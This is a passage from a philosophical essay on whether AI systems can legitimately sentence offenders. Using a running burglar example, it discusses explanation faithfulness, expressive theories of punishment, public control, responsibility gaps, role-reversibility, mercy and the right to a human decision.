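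Metikoš and van Domselaar disagree. They warn that explanations which sound fair but don't reflect how the system works can become "procedural sedatives", calming people while the errors continue. They want explanations that are specific to the defendant's case and faithful to how the system works. Courts might then have to use simpler models that people can inspect directly, even if these are sometimes less accurate. A strict rule could exclude language models altogether. The loss of accuracy may be small for some tasks. Rudin argues that simple models can predict reoffending as well as opaque ones. Metikoš and van Domselaar add that defendants who understand the system can correct its mistakes, which may recover some of the lost accuracy.

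Reasons can protect the burglar even when they are unfaithful, provided that the sentence can't stand without them. Suppose the system attributes six months of his sentence to the false conviction but really added them because of his postcode. If the court strikes out the conviction and runs the case again, the system may return 26 months and cite the planning of the burglary instead. If the law requires an appeal court to recalculate the sentence from the stated reasons, he gets 22 months, whatever the system would have done.

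He has less protection if the conviction is genuine, because the stated reason then survives the appeal and the months added for his postcode stay hidden. A prejudiced judge can also hide an improper motive behind a valid reason, but the program would add months to the sentence of every burglar from that postcode. No burglar could discover this from his own file, and neither could most defence lawyers, who have no training in auditing software. Metikoš and van Domselaar take this objection seriously, and other scholars use the term "transparency fallacy" for the hope that explanations will let ordinary people find such faults.

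The burglar needs a justification in plain language, rather than the code, and a chance to answer it. Independent experts need access to the system itself and the power to test it on thousands of files, because only they could find out that postcodes affect sentences.

Metikoš and van Domselaar write about systems that assist a judge. The argument that plausible explanations are enough works best when a judge can say why he relied on the system's output, because the defendant can then challenge those reasons. An automated sentence has to meet a higher standard because, without a judge, the system's own reasons are the only ones the defendant can challenge.

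Someone must also hear the defendant's challenge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that human appeals can't solve the problem with AI sentencing, because every defendant would appeal on the ground that his sentence had no rationale, and a judge would have to decide each case afresh, making the system redundant. He also fears that tired judges would simply approve the system's sentences. That fear is reasonable. But the system would be redundant only if the courts accepted his syntax argument as a ground of appeal. Otherwise, the burglar would have to say what was wrong with the reasons he got, and the appeal court could decide that point without deciding the whole case afresh.

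A human may not need to decide every such point. A second program with access to different records could establish that the conviction belongs to another man. But if the burglar argues that six months is too much for one old theft, he is challenging the rule. Whoever decides that challenge must be able to change the rule for everyone and defend the change in public, which in practice means judges or lawmakers.

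The demand for reasons therefore requires people who can revise the rules, but it doesn't require a human to set each sentence. It also gives the burglar grounds to refuse a sentence from a language model until tests show that the model's stated reasons determine its sentences. Thomsen's hand-built program could meet the demand if the state published the program's rules and the burglar could appeal, whereas a judge who announced 26 months without giving reasons would not.

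## Whether a machine can condemn an offender on the public's behalf

Suppose the system gives the burglar sound reasons for his 26 months in prison and a proper chance to challenge them. Someone could still object that a sentence should express blame as well as lock him up, and that a program can't blame anyone.

### Why a prison sentence differs from a parking fine

The idea that punishment expresses blame owes most to the American philosopher Joel Feinberg and his 1965 article "The Expressive Function of Punishment". A driver who parks illegally pays a fine and a burglar goes to prison. Both lose something for breaking a rule, but only the burglar's loss expresses the community's condemnation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* lists demotions and failing grades among the other losses Feinberg classed as mere penalties.

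*Punishment as Language* quotes Feinberg's description of punishment as a "conventional device for the expression of attitudes of resentment and indignation", and of disapproval. These attitudes may belong to the authority that punishes or to the people in whose name it acts. Hanna notes that Feinberg included both condemnation and hardship in his definition of legal punishment.

The line between punishments and penalties isn't sharp. Course notes from Pomona College point out that people resent drivers who speed dangerously or park in spaces for disabled people, although these drivers usually get only a fine. Some fines therefore seem to express condemnation, which is a problem for Feinberg's classification but doesn't cast much doubt on the claim that prison expresses it.

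Feinberg thought condemnation lets a state do things that hardship alone can't, such as officially disowning an act or refusing to acquiesce in it. If a state forbade burglary but never punished it, victims might conclude that nobody cared much about it. Isaac Taylor, in *Justice by Algorithm*, thinks this effect on victims may matter most, because people's self-respect can depend on whether others treat their rights as important.

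Critics of Feinberg object that a state could condemn people without imprisoning them. A court could announce that a burglary was wrong and send the burglar home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, revised 2026) describes a reply by the philosopher Antony Duff. Duff sees punishment as a kind of secular penance that focuses the offender's mind on what he did and gives him a way to make amends. Others answer that an apology is worth little if the state forces the offender to make it.

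Taylor can stay out of this dispute because his claim is about sentencing. He thinks a judge condemns an offender by sentencing him, and that this condemnation is worth keeping whatever justifies the prison term. Condemning an offender in court doesn't lengthen his sentence, so someone who supports prison only as a deterrent can still welcome it.

### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

When a judge gives a burglar close to the maximum sentence and explains that he planned the crime carefully and shows no remorse, she tells him that his burglary was worse than most. Even if she explains nothing, people can infer this from the length of the term. Taylor quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that punishment tells the offender "this is how wrong what you did was".

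Taylor imagines two judges to examine what might be lost by using a program to set sentences. Judge Judy considers everything relevant to a case and decides on a sentence. Judge Joe always follows a program called ProTRACTOR, which is as good as Judy at finding the appropriate sentence. Taylor accepts that few real judges would behave like Joe, although automation bias may lead some to behave much like him.

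Taylor argues that Joe doesn't control the content of any particular sentence, because he has given up using his legal power to reject recommendations. Responsibility requires control, so Joe isn't responsible for that content either. Taylor then argues that a judge can condemn only through sentences he is responsible for. When Joe gives one burglar 26 months and another 20, he doesn't express the view that the first burglary was worse, because he has no such view. Taylor concludes that Joe's sentencing condemns no one.

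Taylor agrees that we would hold Joe responsible if he relied on a program he knew to be bad, but he distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. *Accountability* is about whether someone deserves praise or blame. *Attributability* is about whether an act is someone's own, so that it reflects his values and he can answer for it. Joe's sentences are not attributable to him in this sense. If ProTRACTOR had a racial bias that nobody could have discovered, his sentences would be biased even if he wasn't. We could reasonably ask him why he leaves his cases to the program, but it would make no sense to ask him why a particular burglar got 26 months and not 24.

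### Meaningful public control

Taylor takes his solution from the debate about autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners speak of "meaningful human control". A commander who is allowed to veto a weapon's choice of target but lacks the time or knowledge to do so doesn't have meaningful control. Taylor considers three ways of applying the idea to sentencing.

One option is to require that judges have meaningful control over each sentence. They could read a program's recommendation, but they would have to understand its reasons and decide whether they agreed. Taylor thinks this would preserve condemnation but might be hard to achieve, because programs can be too complex for judges to understand and companies may keep the details secret. *Privatizing Sentencing* explains that the court in *State v. Loomis* allowed a secret risk tool partly because the judge knew no more about it than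 the defendant did. By Taylor's standard, the judge's ignorance makes matters worse, because a judge can't adopt reasons he has never seen.

A weaker requirement is that some human have meaningful control, perhaps while designing the program. Designers who decide that a hateful motive adds a year to a sentence are, in a way, condemning everyone who acts from such a motive. But Taylor thinks it matters who the designers are, because a victim wants to know that the community takes her rights seriously, and she can't learn that from a private programmer's opinion.

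He therefore settles on *meaningful public control*, which requires that agents with standing to act for the political community have meaningful control over sentencing decisions. These agents could be judges or members of a public agency who design the program. The principle limits how a state may build an automated sentencing system but does not rule one out.

Taylor doesn't think public agents have to be public employees. A company's engineers can qualify if democratic bodies effectively control what they do, for example through a contract that specifies the program in detail. He sees that this makes outsourcing less attractive, since a state that can specify a program so precisely might as well build it. Applied to some possible designs, his principle gives roughly these results:

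| Design | Does anyone control why it gives the sentences it does? | Do they act for the public? | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that a public agency writes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules that a company writes to a detailed public specification | Yes | Yes, if officials enforce the specification | Probably |
| Rules that a company chooses and keeps secret | Yes, the company | No | No |
| A public agency's machine-learning model that nobody can explain | No | Yes | No |
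| A public agency's machine-learning model that officials can explain and revise | To some extent | Yes | Perhaps |

Thomsen's hand-built program would easily qualify as condemning offenders on the public's behalf if a public body wrote its published rules. The case is much harder to make for language models, because nobody writes their rules and the available explanations of their behavior can't yet show that officials control it.

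Taylor also considers whether some states lack the moral standing to condemn anyone. The philosopher Tommie Shelby argues that a state may lose this standing if it is complicit in the crimes it punishes, and suspects that this is true of the United States. He suggests that such a state should punish only to contain violent crime. Taylor argues that something would still be lost if such a state left sentencing to a private company's program, because keeping public agents in control would make the state's hypocrisy easier to see. This is a good reason for openness, but it has little to do with condemnation, and a state could be just as open by publishing the program's rules.

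### Ryberg's reply

In a reply to Taylor, Jesper Ryberg, who doubts that we have the theory needed to compare judges' sentences with those of algorithms, questions whether the sentencing process should condemn at all and whether Joe's way of sentencing would prevent it from doing so.

If condemnation is valuable for its effects, Taylor needs evidence that those effects occur, and Ryberg points out that Taylor offers none. He would also need evidence that the sentencing process adds something. By the time a judge sentences the burglar, everyone already knows from the conviction that he did wrong, and the prison term will convey the same message. Even if condemnation at sentencing adds a benefit, it might be smaller than the benefits of faster, cheaper or more consistent sentencing.

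Ryberg thinks Taylor's premise is no easier to defend if condemnation matters because offenders deserve it. If the burglar deserves the condemnation that 26 months in prison conveys, the state gives it to him by imprisoning him for 26 months. The way the court chose the number would matter only if the sentencing process had to convey condemnation before the punishment could. Taylor suggests this might be so, but Ryberg finds no argument for it.

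Some philosophers would welcome a sentencing process with less blame. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Nicola Lacey and Hanna Pickard argue that the anger in blame has contributed to harsh sentences and mass imprisonment. They want the state to treat offenders as responsible for what they did without blaming them.

Ryberg's other argument accepts, for the sake of discussion, that sentencing should condemn. He imagines Judy and Joe each telling an offender in open court that what he did was wrong and that he will go to prison for it. The offender and the public take both statements as condemnation. Ryberg then asks what could make Joe's statement less genuine:

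- **Openness.** Joe speaks as publicly as Judy does. His program may be opaque, but Judy doesn't reveal everything that influenced her either, and may not know it herself.
- **Feeling.** Judges often feel no indignation, particularly about petty thefts, and sometimes they pity the offender. Joe, on the other hand, may be indignant, because he knows from the trial what the offender did.
- **Reasoning.** Some countries set fixed fines for minor shoplifting. A judge who imposes one hasn't reasoned about the amount but can still condemn the shoplifter.
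- **Values.** Many American judges have opposed "three-strikes" laws, which require long sentences for repeat offenders. They still condemn the people they sentence under those laws.
- **Standing.** Joe remains a judge with authority to speak for the community. If his standing depended on whether his sentences reflected the community's values, he would do as well as Judy, since their sentences are the same.

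Ryberg ends with an analogy in which a president apologises to a minority whom the state has mistreated and lets an algorithm calculate their compensation. Officials would have arrived at the same amount. It is hard to believe that the algorithm makes the apology any less genuine.

### What survives of Taylor's argument

Ryberg is right that Joe doesn't need to feel indignant. Feinberg's definition allows a judge to express the attitudes of the people he represents, as an ambassador can deliver a protest without being angry. Skillen warns in *How to Say Things with Walls* that the word "expression" covers several things that writers tend to confuse. These include a judge's feelings and his considered view of the offence. Taylor's argument is stronger if it is about the considered view.

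The apology analogy is less convincing because compensation accompanies an apology, whereas the length of a prison sentence is part of what the court tells the offender. A closer comparison would be a president who lets a program choose between "a regrettable mistake" and "a grave crime", and always reads out the phrase it returns. People who learned of this might believe that the president was sorry but doubt that anyone had considered how badly the state had treated them. They could have this doubt even if officials would have picked the same words.

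Joe is in a similar position. He can tell the burglar that burglary is wrong and mean it, so Taylor goes too far when he says that Joe's sentencing isn't condemnatory at all. But Joe can't express his own view of how wrong this burglary was, because he hasn't formed one.

That is a loss, though probably a small one. Nobody can hear a difference in blame between 25 months and 26. The difference between 12 months and 36 does convey something, but Joe could easily form a view about that from what he heard in court. If he thought 26 months was about right and would have objected to 40, he would no longer quite be the Joe that Taylor describes. He would still rely heavily on the program, but he could endorse most of what the sentence expressed.

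### Whether a legislature could do the condemning

When a judge imposes a fixed fine on a shoplifter, the lawmakers who set the amount have decided how seriously to condemn the offence, and the judge conveys their decision. Lawmakers who adopt an automated sentencing system might be condemning offenders in the same way. If so, the sentences a court announced would express the community's view even if no judge had chosen them. Taylor's principle allows for this, since elected lawmakers are clearly public agents.

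This works fairly well for written rules. Suppose lawmakers debate and approve a program that applies the rules behind the burglar's 26 months, from the 36-month starting point to the discount for his guilty plea. They have taken a position on how bad this kind of burglary is. They know nothing about this burglar, so their condemnation is general, and the conviction applies it to him. The owners of the house may want someone to consider what he did to them in particular, but fixed terms and detailed guidelines already leave less room for that.

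Lawmakers can less easily condemn an offender through a system whose rules nobody wrote. If a language model treated the theft of jewellery as much worse than the theft of a laptop, the lawmakers who voted to use it wouldn't have expressed that opinion. Approving in advance whatever sentences it gives is like signing a blank sheet of paper. The signer may be bound by what someone else writes on it, but the words don't express his view.

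Lawmakers could reduce this problem by testing the model on several hundred sample cases before they voted, publishing the sentences it gave, and requiring changes where they disagreed. They would then have taken a position on cases like those, though not on very different ones, and developers would have to repeat the process whenever they changed the model. Taylor mentions a theory that delegates act in the public's name if they remain open to political guidance and intervention. This arrangement might satisfy that theory, but he suspects that genuine representation requires more.

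On all of these accounts, the machine itself condemns no one. It can convey the community's condemnation, as a printed letter conveys its author's, provided that some person or institution has formed the view it conveys.

### Who answers for a wrong sentence

Suppose a fault makes the program ignore guilty pleas, and the burglar gets 39 months instead of 26. The judge followed the program, a company built it and the legislature approved it. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, points out that such a system can't be accountable for its decisions. It is also difficult to show that the institution that uses the system or the people who developed it are responsible, or how they should share the blame. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*.

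"Responsible" has many meanings, so the gap is easier to assess if we ask what the burglar wants someone to do. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) asked people about eight notions of responsibility in bail decisions where an AI program or a person advised the judge.

The burglar first wants a shorter sentence, which an appeal court can give him. Only the people who control the program can correct the fault for other offenders. If he has already served too long, he may also want compensation. The state is the obvious one to pay, since it imprisoned him and chose to use the program, and it could try to recover the money from the company. Taylor discusses David Miller's idea of *outcome responsibility*, which is about who should bear the burdens of a result. Under this idea, the public could have to pay for a bad sentence even if the sentence wasn't its own decision in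 the way condemnation requires.

Blame is harder to assign, and it depends on what each party could have known. The judge should have noticed that the program gave no discount for the plea, because the plea is in the file, but he could hardly have noticed a hidden effect of the burglar's postcode. Taylor is inclined to say that Joe isn't responsible for an occasional unjust sentence from a generally reliable program, though he reports that people's intuitions differ. The company is to blame if it skipped tests that would have revealed the fault, as is the legislature if it approved the program without asking for tests.

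Everyone might also have acted reasonably, in which case nobody deserves blame. This can happen without AI, for example when a careful judge relies on a criminal record that contains an error. Some philosophers even think a responsibility gap can be welcome. When an official wrongs a citizen, the citizen's suffering and the official's wrongdoing are both bad, while a machine's error may involve only the suffering, although this is unlikely to console someone who has spent an extra year in prison.

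The greater danger is that somebody is careless and each party can plausibly blame the others. A state can reduce this danger by assigning duties before it uses the system. It could require the judge to check the facts and the stated reasons, the company to report faults, and a named public body to test the program and defend its rules. If one of them failed in its duty, the burglar would know whom to blame. But there might still be nobody who had decided that he should serve 39 months and could explain why.

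### Whose interest condemnation serves

If the owners of the burgled house learn that nobody considered how bad the crime was, they may feel that the state hasn't taken it seriously. The burglar is unlikely to object to being blamed too little. Feinberg and Taylor value condemnation mainly for what it does for victims and the public. *P.F. Strawson on Punishment and the Hypothesis of Symbolic Retribution* similarly treats punishment as a way of showing respect for the victim.

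*Rethinking Expressive Theories of Punishment* distinguishes communication, which addresses the offender, from denunciation, which addresses the society whose rules he broke. It argues that denunciation is the better basis for justifying punishment, partly because it explains why punishment is public. If the state only wanted to tell a burglar he had done wrong, it could do so in private.

Recent laws in England and Wales suggest that sentencing hearings matter to victims. The *Victims and Courts Act 2026* lets the Crown Court, which deals with serious offences, order an offender in custody to attend his sentencing. Officers may use reasonable force to bring an adult to court, and an offender who refuses without a reasonable excuse commits contempt of court. The power was not yet in force when the Act became law. In *Victims come first in new justice law*, the government presented the power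 as a measure for victims. The Victims' Commissioner (2026) called sentencing one of the few moments when victims and their families have a voice. The *Sentencing Act 2026* also provides for victims to receive transcripts of the judge's sentencing remarks.

An offender who stays in his cell gets the same prison term as one who attends the hearing, so lawmakers evidently see some value in the hearing itself. That gives Taylor part of the evidence that Ryberg says is missing, but it doesn't show that victims need the judge to choose the length of the term. Joe could rely on the program and still hold the same hearing, with the offender in the dock and the family in court. To find out what victims would lose, researchers would have to ask victims who knew he relied on the program. Some might even prefer the program if they thought judges tended to trivialize crimes like the one they had suffered.

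Duff's theory gives the burglar more of a stake. If punishment should persuade him that he did wrong, he has an interest in having someone address him as a person who can understand this. Duff also thinks an offender must be free to reject the message, so the burglar's interest is in receiving it, whether or not it persuades him. The conviction and Joe's words in court may satisfy that interest.

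Condemnation therefore gives a state a reason to keep public agents in control of sentencing, and may give victims a complaint if the state doesn't. It gives the burglar much weaker grounds for demanding a judge. If he asked to be sentenced by the program, the owners of the house could still object, because the condemnation was mainly for their benefit and he can't give it up for them.

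## Whether the person who punishes must share the defendant's position

The burglar may have more reason to care who judges him than whether the sentence condemns him. A judge who sends him to prison for breaking into a house would face prison herself if she broke into one. An AI system would not, and neither would the imaginary alien judge, whom no human court could try. Some critics of AI sentencing think this disqualifies both, however good their sentences are.

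### Role-reversible judgement

Two American law professors, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), give the fullest version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They look for a reason to keep human judges even if machines make better decisions. They therefore don't rely on the common defence that people catch disastrous mistakes which machines miss, because they find it plausible today but expect it to "wear thin" as technology improves.

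Their reason is *role-reversibility*. Judgement is role-reversible if the person judging could in principle be in the defendant's position. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who described democracy as ruling and being ruled in turn.

The argument is roughly that citizens of a democracy are equals who govern themselves, so when the state punishes one of them, it should be enforcing a limit they have all set for themselves. A judge who lives under the same law can honestly tell a burglar that "we" decided to send burglars to prison, and that today the rule happens to apply to him and not to her. An AI system can't honestly say this, because the rule doesn't bind it.

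Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think a judge must be someone who could be sentenced herself. It isn't enough for her to imagine accepting the same sentence. A language model would therefore not qualify, even if it wrote a moving description of prison life.

They expect role-reversibility to help the burglar in two ways. A judge who thinks "there but for the grace of God" feels the gravity of what she is imposing, and because she is subject to the same law, the sentence is an act of self-government. Feeling that gravity matters partly because it may lead to better sentences. The burglar gets 26 months either way, so in this case the argument depends mostly on the claim about self-government.

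Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors come from the public, decide a case, and return to ordinary lives in which they could face trial themselves. They admit this isn't why juries came about, but think it is among the best reasons to keep them. They would accept robot jurors and judges once there are robot defendants. In *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?*, Henderson suggests that robots might replace prosecutors and defence lawyers within decades, provided the final decision stays human or at least role-reversible.

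Tasioulas also appeals to reciprocity between citizens, and adds that machines have no share in human solidarity and can't be accountable for their decisions as a human judge can. These points are separate, because reciprocity depends on living under the same law, while solidarity depends on a shared condition. The judge can also be frightened, miss her children and lose years she won't get back. Accountability depends on people being able to demand that she explain her decision afterwards. A visiting foreign judge could feel solidarity with the burglar without being his fellow citizen, and a software company could be accountable for his sentence without sharing his condition.

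### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that role-reversibility also facilitates mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate "even in principle". *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), UConn School of Law's summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, concludes more cautiously that mercy will be "far harder to automate". Its reason is that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules can't fully explain it.

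On this view, mercy differs from mitigation. When the judge takes months off for the burglar's guilty plea and remorse, she is still working out what he ought to get. She shows mercy only if she then gives him less than that, such as 20 months when she has decided he ought to get 26. The value of this leniency seems to depend partly on her freedom to withhold it. Similarly, a tenant has somebody to thank when a landlord forgives a month's rent, but not when a software error saves the tenant the same amount.

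A defender of AI sentencing can reply that a program could weigh everything that moves a merciful judge, such as a dying parent, small children or the offender's own illness, and would never be too tired or irritable to do so.

But turning mercy into a rule changes what the offender receives. A merciful judge has a reason to be lenient but isn't obliged to act on it. If the program takes six months off for every burglar with a dying parent, each of them is entitled to the reduction and can appeal if he doesn't get it. If it picks one in five of them at random, nobody is entitled to the reduction, but those who get it are only lucky.

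This shows that a fixed set of rules can't be merciful in the way a judge can, but it leaves open whether another kind of machine could be. A language model might shorten a sentence after reading a letter from the burglar's daughter, even though no rule required it to. People can also show mercy through rules. Lawmakers who release every prisoner over 80 give up punishment they could have insisted on, and a computer could draw up the list. It is therefore too strong to claim that mercy is impossible to automate in principle. A program can carry out mercy that people have granted, but it is much less clear that it could grant mercy on the public's behalf.

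Some theorists don't want courts to be merciful at all. Gray (2024), in *Mercy in Context*, lists several, including Jeffrie Murphy, who calls mercy a vice that comes from dangerous sentimentality, and Dan Markel, who argues that it undermines "a basic norm of reciprocity and fair dealing". Mercy's defenders include Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff. Markel's complaint is awkward for Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, because he appeals to the same value they do. If two burglars deserve 26 months and one gets 20 out of mercy, the other can say that the court hasn't treated him as an equal. A judge may also find it easiest to think "there but for the grace of God" about defendants who remind her of herself, so her mercy could favour people of her own class or race.

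The burglar who gets 26 months receives no mercy, whether the judge or the system sets the sentence. Tasioulas counts mercy among the important values to which nobody has a right. The burglar can therefore hardly complain that he received none, but he might still complain if nobody was free to consider showing him any.

### Whether delegation itself wrongs the defendant

Handing the decision to a machine may wrong the burglar even if mercy has no place in court. The philosopher Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that outsourcing high-stakes decisions to AI "runs the risk of degrading human dignity", even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. She accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall. She focuses on people who already have duties to those they decide about, such as judges and doctors.

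She thinks such delegation denies the defendant *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are entitled to simply as human moral agents. To show this respect, someone has to "bear the moral weight" of the sentence, which means understanding how 26 months in prison will affect this man's life, endorsing the sentence as their own decision and telling him so. A judge who merely reads out a program's answer doesn't do this.

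Susienka's objection is that the judge had a duty to the defendant and passed it to something that can't perform it. This differs from the responsibility gap because the objection applies even when the sentence is correct and everyone knows whose job it was to set it.

One reply is that a machine that judges everyone by the same standard treats people as equals. Susienka answers that identical treatment isn't recognition, because nobody has seen the defendant as a person of equal worth in a vulnerable position. That is plausible, but many defendants don't get recognition now. A magistrate with 40 cases to finish before lunch may barely look at the defendant, who gains little from the fact that a better magistrate would have done more.

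Her argument also allows for programs that propose a sentence. If a judge can take responsibility for a term that lawmakers fixed, she can presumably take responsibility for the 26 months a program proposes, provided she has considered the man and agrees with the sentence.

Susienka thinks delegation also degrades the people who delegate. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies break down when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for society. People who apply a law to a particular person have to consider whether the law is right. Susienka mentions those who defied the US Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped slavery. A program could have enforced that Act without any official having to face the person being sent back.

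This worry is serious when many decisions are automated over many years, but it applies less to one burglar's sentence. Susienka doesn't want to stop people from having AI judges if they prefer them, perhaps because human judges have treated them with prejudice. Although the burglar may be able to waive the respect that the judge owes him, he can't consent on everyone else's behalf to a society that stops taking responsibility for punishment.

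### Judges who will never stand in the dock

Critics of role-reversibility can point out that judges rarely share defendants' circumstances. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, note that judges often hold office for long periods and decide cases about people much less fortunate than themselves. The law against burglary applies to the judge too, but she is unlikely to need the money from a stolen laptop. If judges must have a realistic chance of changing places with defendants, the objection to AI judges also applies to most courts.

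Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that the possibility is enough. Sparks and Jayaram doubt this. They imagine a society that selects some young people at random to be rulers for life, with wide discretion in interpreting the law. Anyone might have become a ruler, but it would be hard to see the rulers' decisions as democratic. The example shows that the mere possibility that two people might have swapped places isn't enough. It is less effective against the idea that a judge must be liable to punishment under the law she applies, because Sparks and Jayaram don't say whether the rulers can be punished under the law they interpret.

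A fair machine may even respect equality better than a distant judge. Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, holds that people are unfree when they depend on someone else's arbitrary will, even if that person is kind, as when a slave has a gentle master. Pettit's test is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. The burglar can't easily do that with a judge who may give him anything from one to four years. He has reason to wear his best suit, look humble and hope she is in a good mood. He doesn't need to please a program, because it has no moods or will of its own.

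Sparks and Jayaram argue that automation would reduce domination, provided that the people's representatives or their delegates introduce the program, citizens can contest its decisions, and it uses only factors that everyone can accept. Otherwise the program might just carry out its designers' will. They also discuss a rival theory on which domination consists in having an inferior status. A caste system's rules give some people a lower status, whoever applies them. A program that added months for living in a poor district could do the same without any ill will.

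Another reply is that role-reversibility is only a means to other ends. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) argues in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that AI judges might achieve those ends without it, so democracy may require it only of human judges. For example, people have a reason not to make cruel rules if they must live under them. A machine gains nothing from being exempt from the law, so it may not need this safeguard.

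The people who design and adopt the program still need such a reason, and they can have one if the program would sentence them too. Lawmakers who would go before the same program if convicted of burglary could tell a burglar that it applies limits "we" have set for ourselves. This largely answers the argument from self-government, at least for a program with published rules that lawmakers understand.

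A burglar sentenced by a machine has no one to face. Sparks and Jayaram argue for automation, but they admit that imagining a prison sentence from a machine produces "a profound sense of unease", even if the sentence is perfectly just. They suggest that we miss the chance to judge the judge in return. The burglar can resent a human judge and blame her for being callous, and she can feel that blame. In a caste system, by contrast, people at the bottom aren't supposed to blame those above them. People can criticise a program, but resentment makes little sense when no will lies behind the decision. They can blame its designers, but the designers may reasonably say that they never foresaw this case.

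Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure that democracy requires this kind of relationship. They compare it to a marriage in which the partners share every decision fairly but never resent or reproach each other. Such a marriage seems to lack something, but society isn't a marriage. The exchange in court is also very one-sided. The judge speaks for as long as she likes, officers lead the burglar away, and she may never learn what he thinks of her. His blame has little effect on her unless she cares about it.

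### The charge of human superiority

In *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, Bracanović (2025) thinks much of the opposition to sentencing algorithms comes from a belief that humans are simply superior to machines, which may be unfounded. He draws on Peter Singer's view that we should give equal weight to similar interests, no matter whose they are. But the tools Bracanović defends produce risk scores for parole decisions, not automated sentences.

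In his main example, a parole board follows a tool's recommendation and refuses to release Mr Blue, an armed robber. Mr Blue's lawyers complain that the tool compared him with other offenders instead of assessing him as an individual. They liken this to estimating a would-be military pilot's weight from his height and metabolism instead of weighing him.

Bracanović replies that nobody can measure a person's future directly, so any prediction depends on what similar people have done. Proving guilt is different. In 2009, DNA from a Berlin jewellery robbery matched identical twins, and both went free because investigators couldn't tell which one had been there. Bracanović says that if a court had convicted them, officials could still have used statistics to assess their risk of reoffending.

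He also argues that equal consideration doesn't always mean equal treatment. In Singer's example, a rescuer with two doses of morphine gives both to the earthquake victim in agony and none to the one in mild pain. Bracanović thinks a convicted offender's interest in an individual assessment may similarly count for less when other people's safety is at risk.

Bracanović's argument is a good answer to Susienka's complaint that AI gives a defendant a report about people like him, at least where officials need a prediction. It doesn't extend easily to the rest of sentencing. How much punishment the burglar deserves depends on what he did, so Bracanović's own distinction between past guilt and future risk gives critics a reason to ask for an individual judgement. Bracanović acknowledges other scholars' warning that algorithms may not distinguish real remorse from remorse that a lawyer expresses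 on an offender's behalf. He thinks this matters less for predicting reoffending, but it could matter a great deal for the burglar's sentence.

Role-reversibility also doesn't assume that humans are superior. The alien might be wiser than any judge and still fail the test, and a robot could pass it once courts could put robots on trial. Similarly, excluding foreign visitors from juries doesn't imply that they are inferior. Bracanović's challenge is more damaging to people who insist on a human judge but can't explain what difference a human makes.

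### An AI system that could suffer or stand trial

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's condition for robot judges suggests that their argument would change if AI systems could be defendants. Legal liability alone would hardly qualify an AI system to judge. Courts in many countries can convict a company of a crime, but few people would conclude that a company may sentence burglars, since it can't lose 26 months of its life. An AI judge would need something comparable to lose. Engineers can copy, pause and restore a program, so it is unclear what that would be unless the system could suffer or had plans of its own that punishment could frustrate.

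Sparks and Jayaram accept that blaming an AI could make sense if it had something equivalent to a will, though they consider this a remote possibility. Susienka argues that even if an AI could bear the moral weight of a decision, we might still be wrong to let it decide, because it would lack the obligations that people have to one another.

There would also be something perverse about building a machine that can suffer so that it can punish people. A state that did this might owe the machine decent treatment as well, and it could more easily have employed a human judge.

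### Who would qualify

On Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument, the person who punishes must have the same civic standing as the defendant. A monarch whom no court can try is human but doesn't have that standing.

| Who sentences the burglar | Could they face the same punishment? | Do they share the human condition? | Does it make sense to blame them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A juror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
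| A career judge | Yes, though it is unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| A monarch above the law | No | Yes | Yes |
| The alien | No | No | Yes |
| A current AI system | No | No | No, on Sparks and Jayaram's view |
| An AI that could suffer and stand trial | Perhaps | In part | Perhaps |

Juries fit the argument better than career judges, because jurors have no lasting power over defendants and soon go back to being ordinary citizens. But juries usually decide guilt and leave the sentence to a judge. Japan's lay judges help decide both, so people who take role-reversibility seriously have reason to want lay people to help sentence the burglar.

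Sentences would probably be less consistent if each person sentenced only once, since they would have little experience of similar cases. Anyone who values reciprocity between punisher and defendant but prefers career judges for the sake of consistency has already accepted losing some reciprocity. A defender of AI sentencing can then ask why they shouldn't give up the rest.

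## When an objection amounts to a right to a human decision

Anyone who gives up some reciprocity for consistency is treating reciprocity as one good among several, which a state may trade for others. If the burglar had a right to a human decision, the state couldn't trade that decision away so easily. Showing that many people want judges, or that judges offer something valuable, isn't enough to establish that he has this right.

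In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq uses Flint, Michigan, as an example of a popular preference. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The human method that replaced it found them far less often. A resident whose defective pipe stayed in the ground surely had a better complaint than a neighbour who disliked the tool.

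In a democracy, the fact that most people want a policy is often a good reason to adopt it, but that reason disappears if they change their minds. If a burglar has a right to be sentenced by a human judge, the burglar would keep that right even if every voter came to prefer an AI system.

Something can also be valuable without anyone having a right to it. A good orchestra makes a city better, but a city without one doesn't wrong its residents. Mercy may be similar, since no defendant is entitled to it. Being sentenced by a fellow citizen might also be better without being something the burglar has a right to demand.

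### Interests, duties and control

Philosophers disagree about what more a right requires. According to the *interest theory*, whose best-known version Joseph Raz published in 1986, a person has a right when, other things being equal, one of their interests is important enough to put someone else under a duty. A prisoner's interest in not being beaten puts his guards under a duty not to beat him, but his interest in a good view from his cell doesn't oblige the state to provide one.

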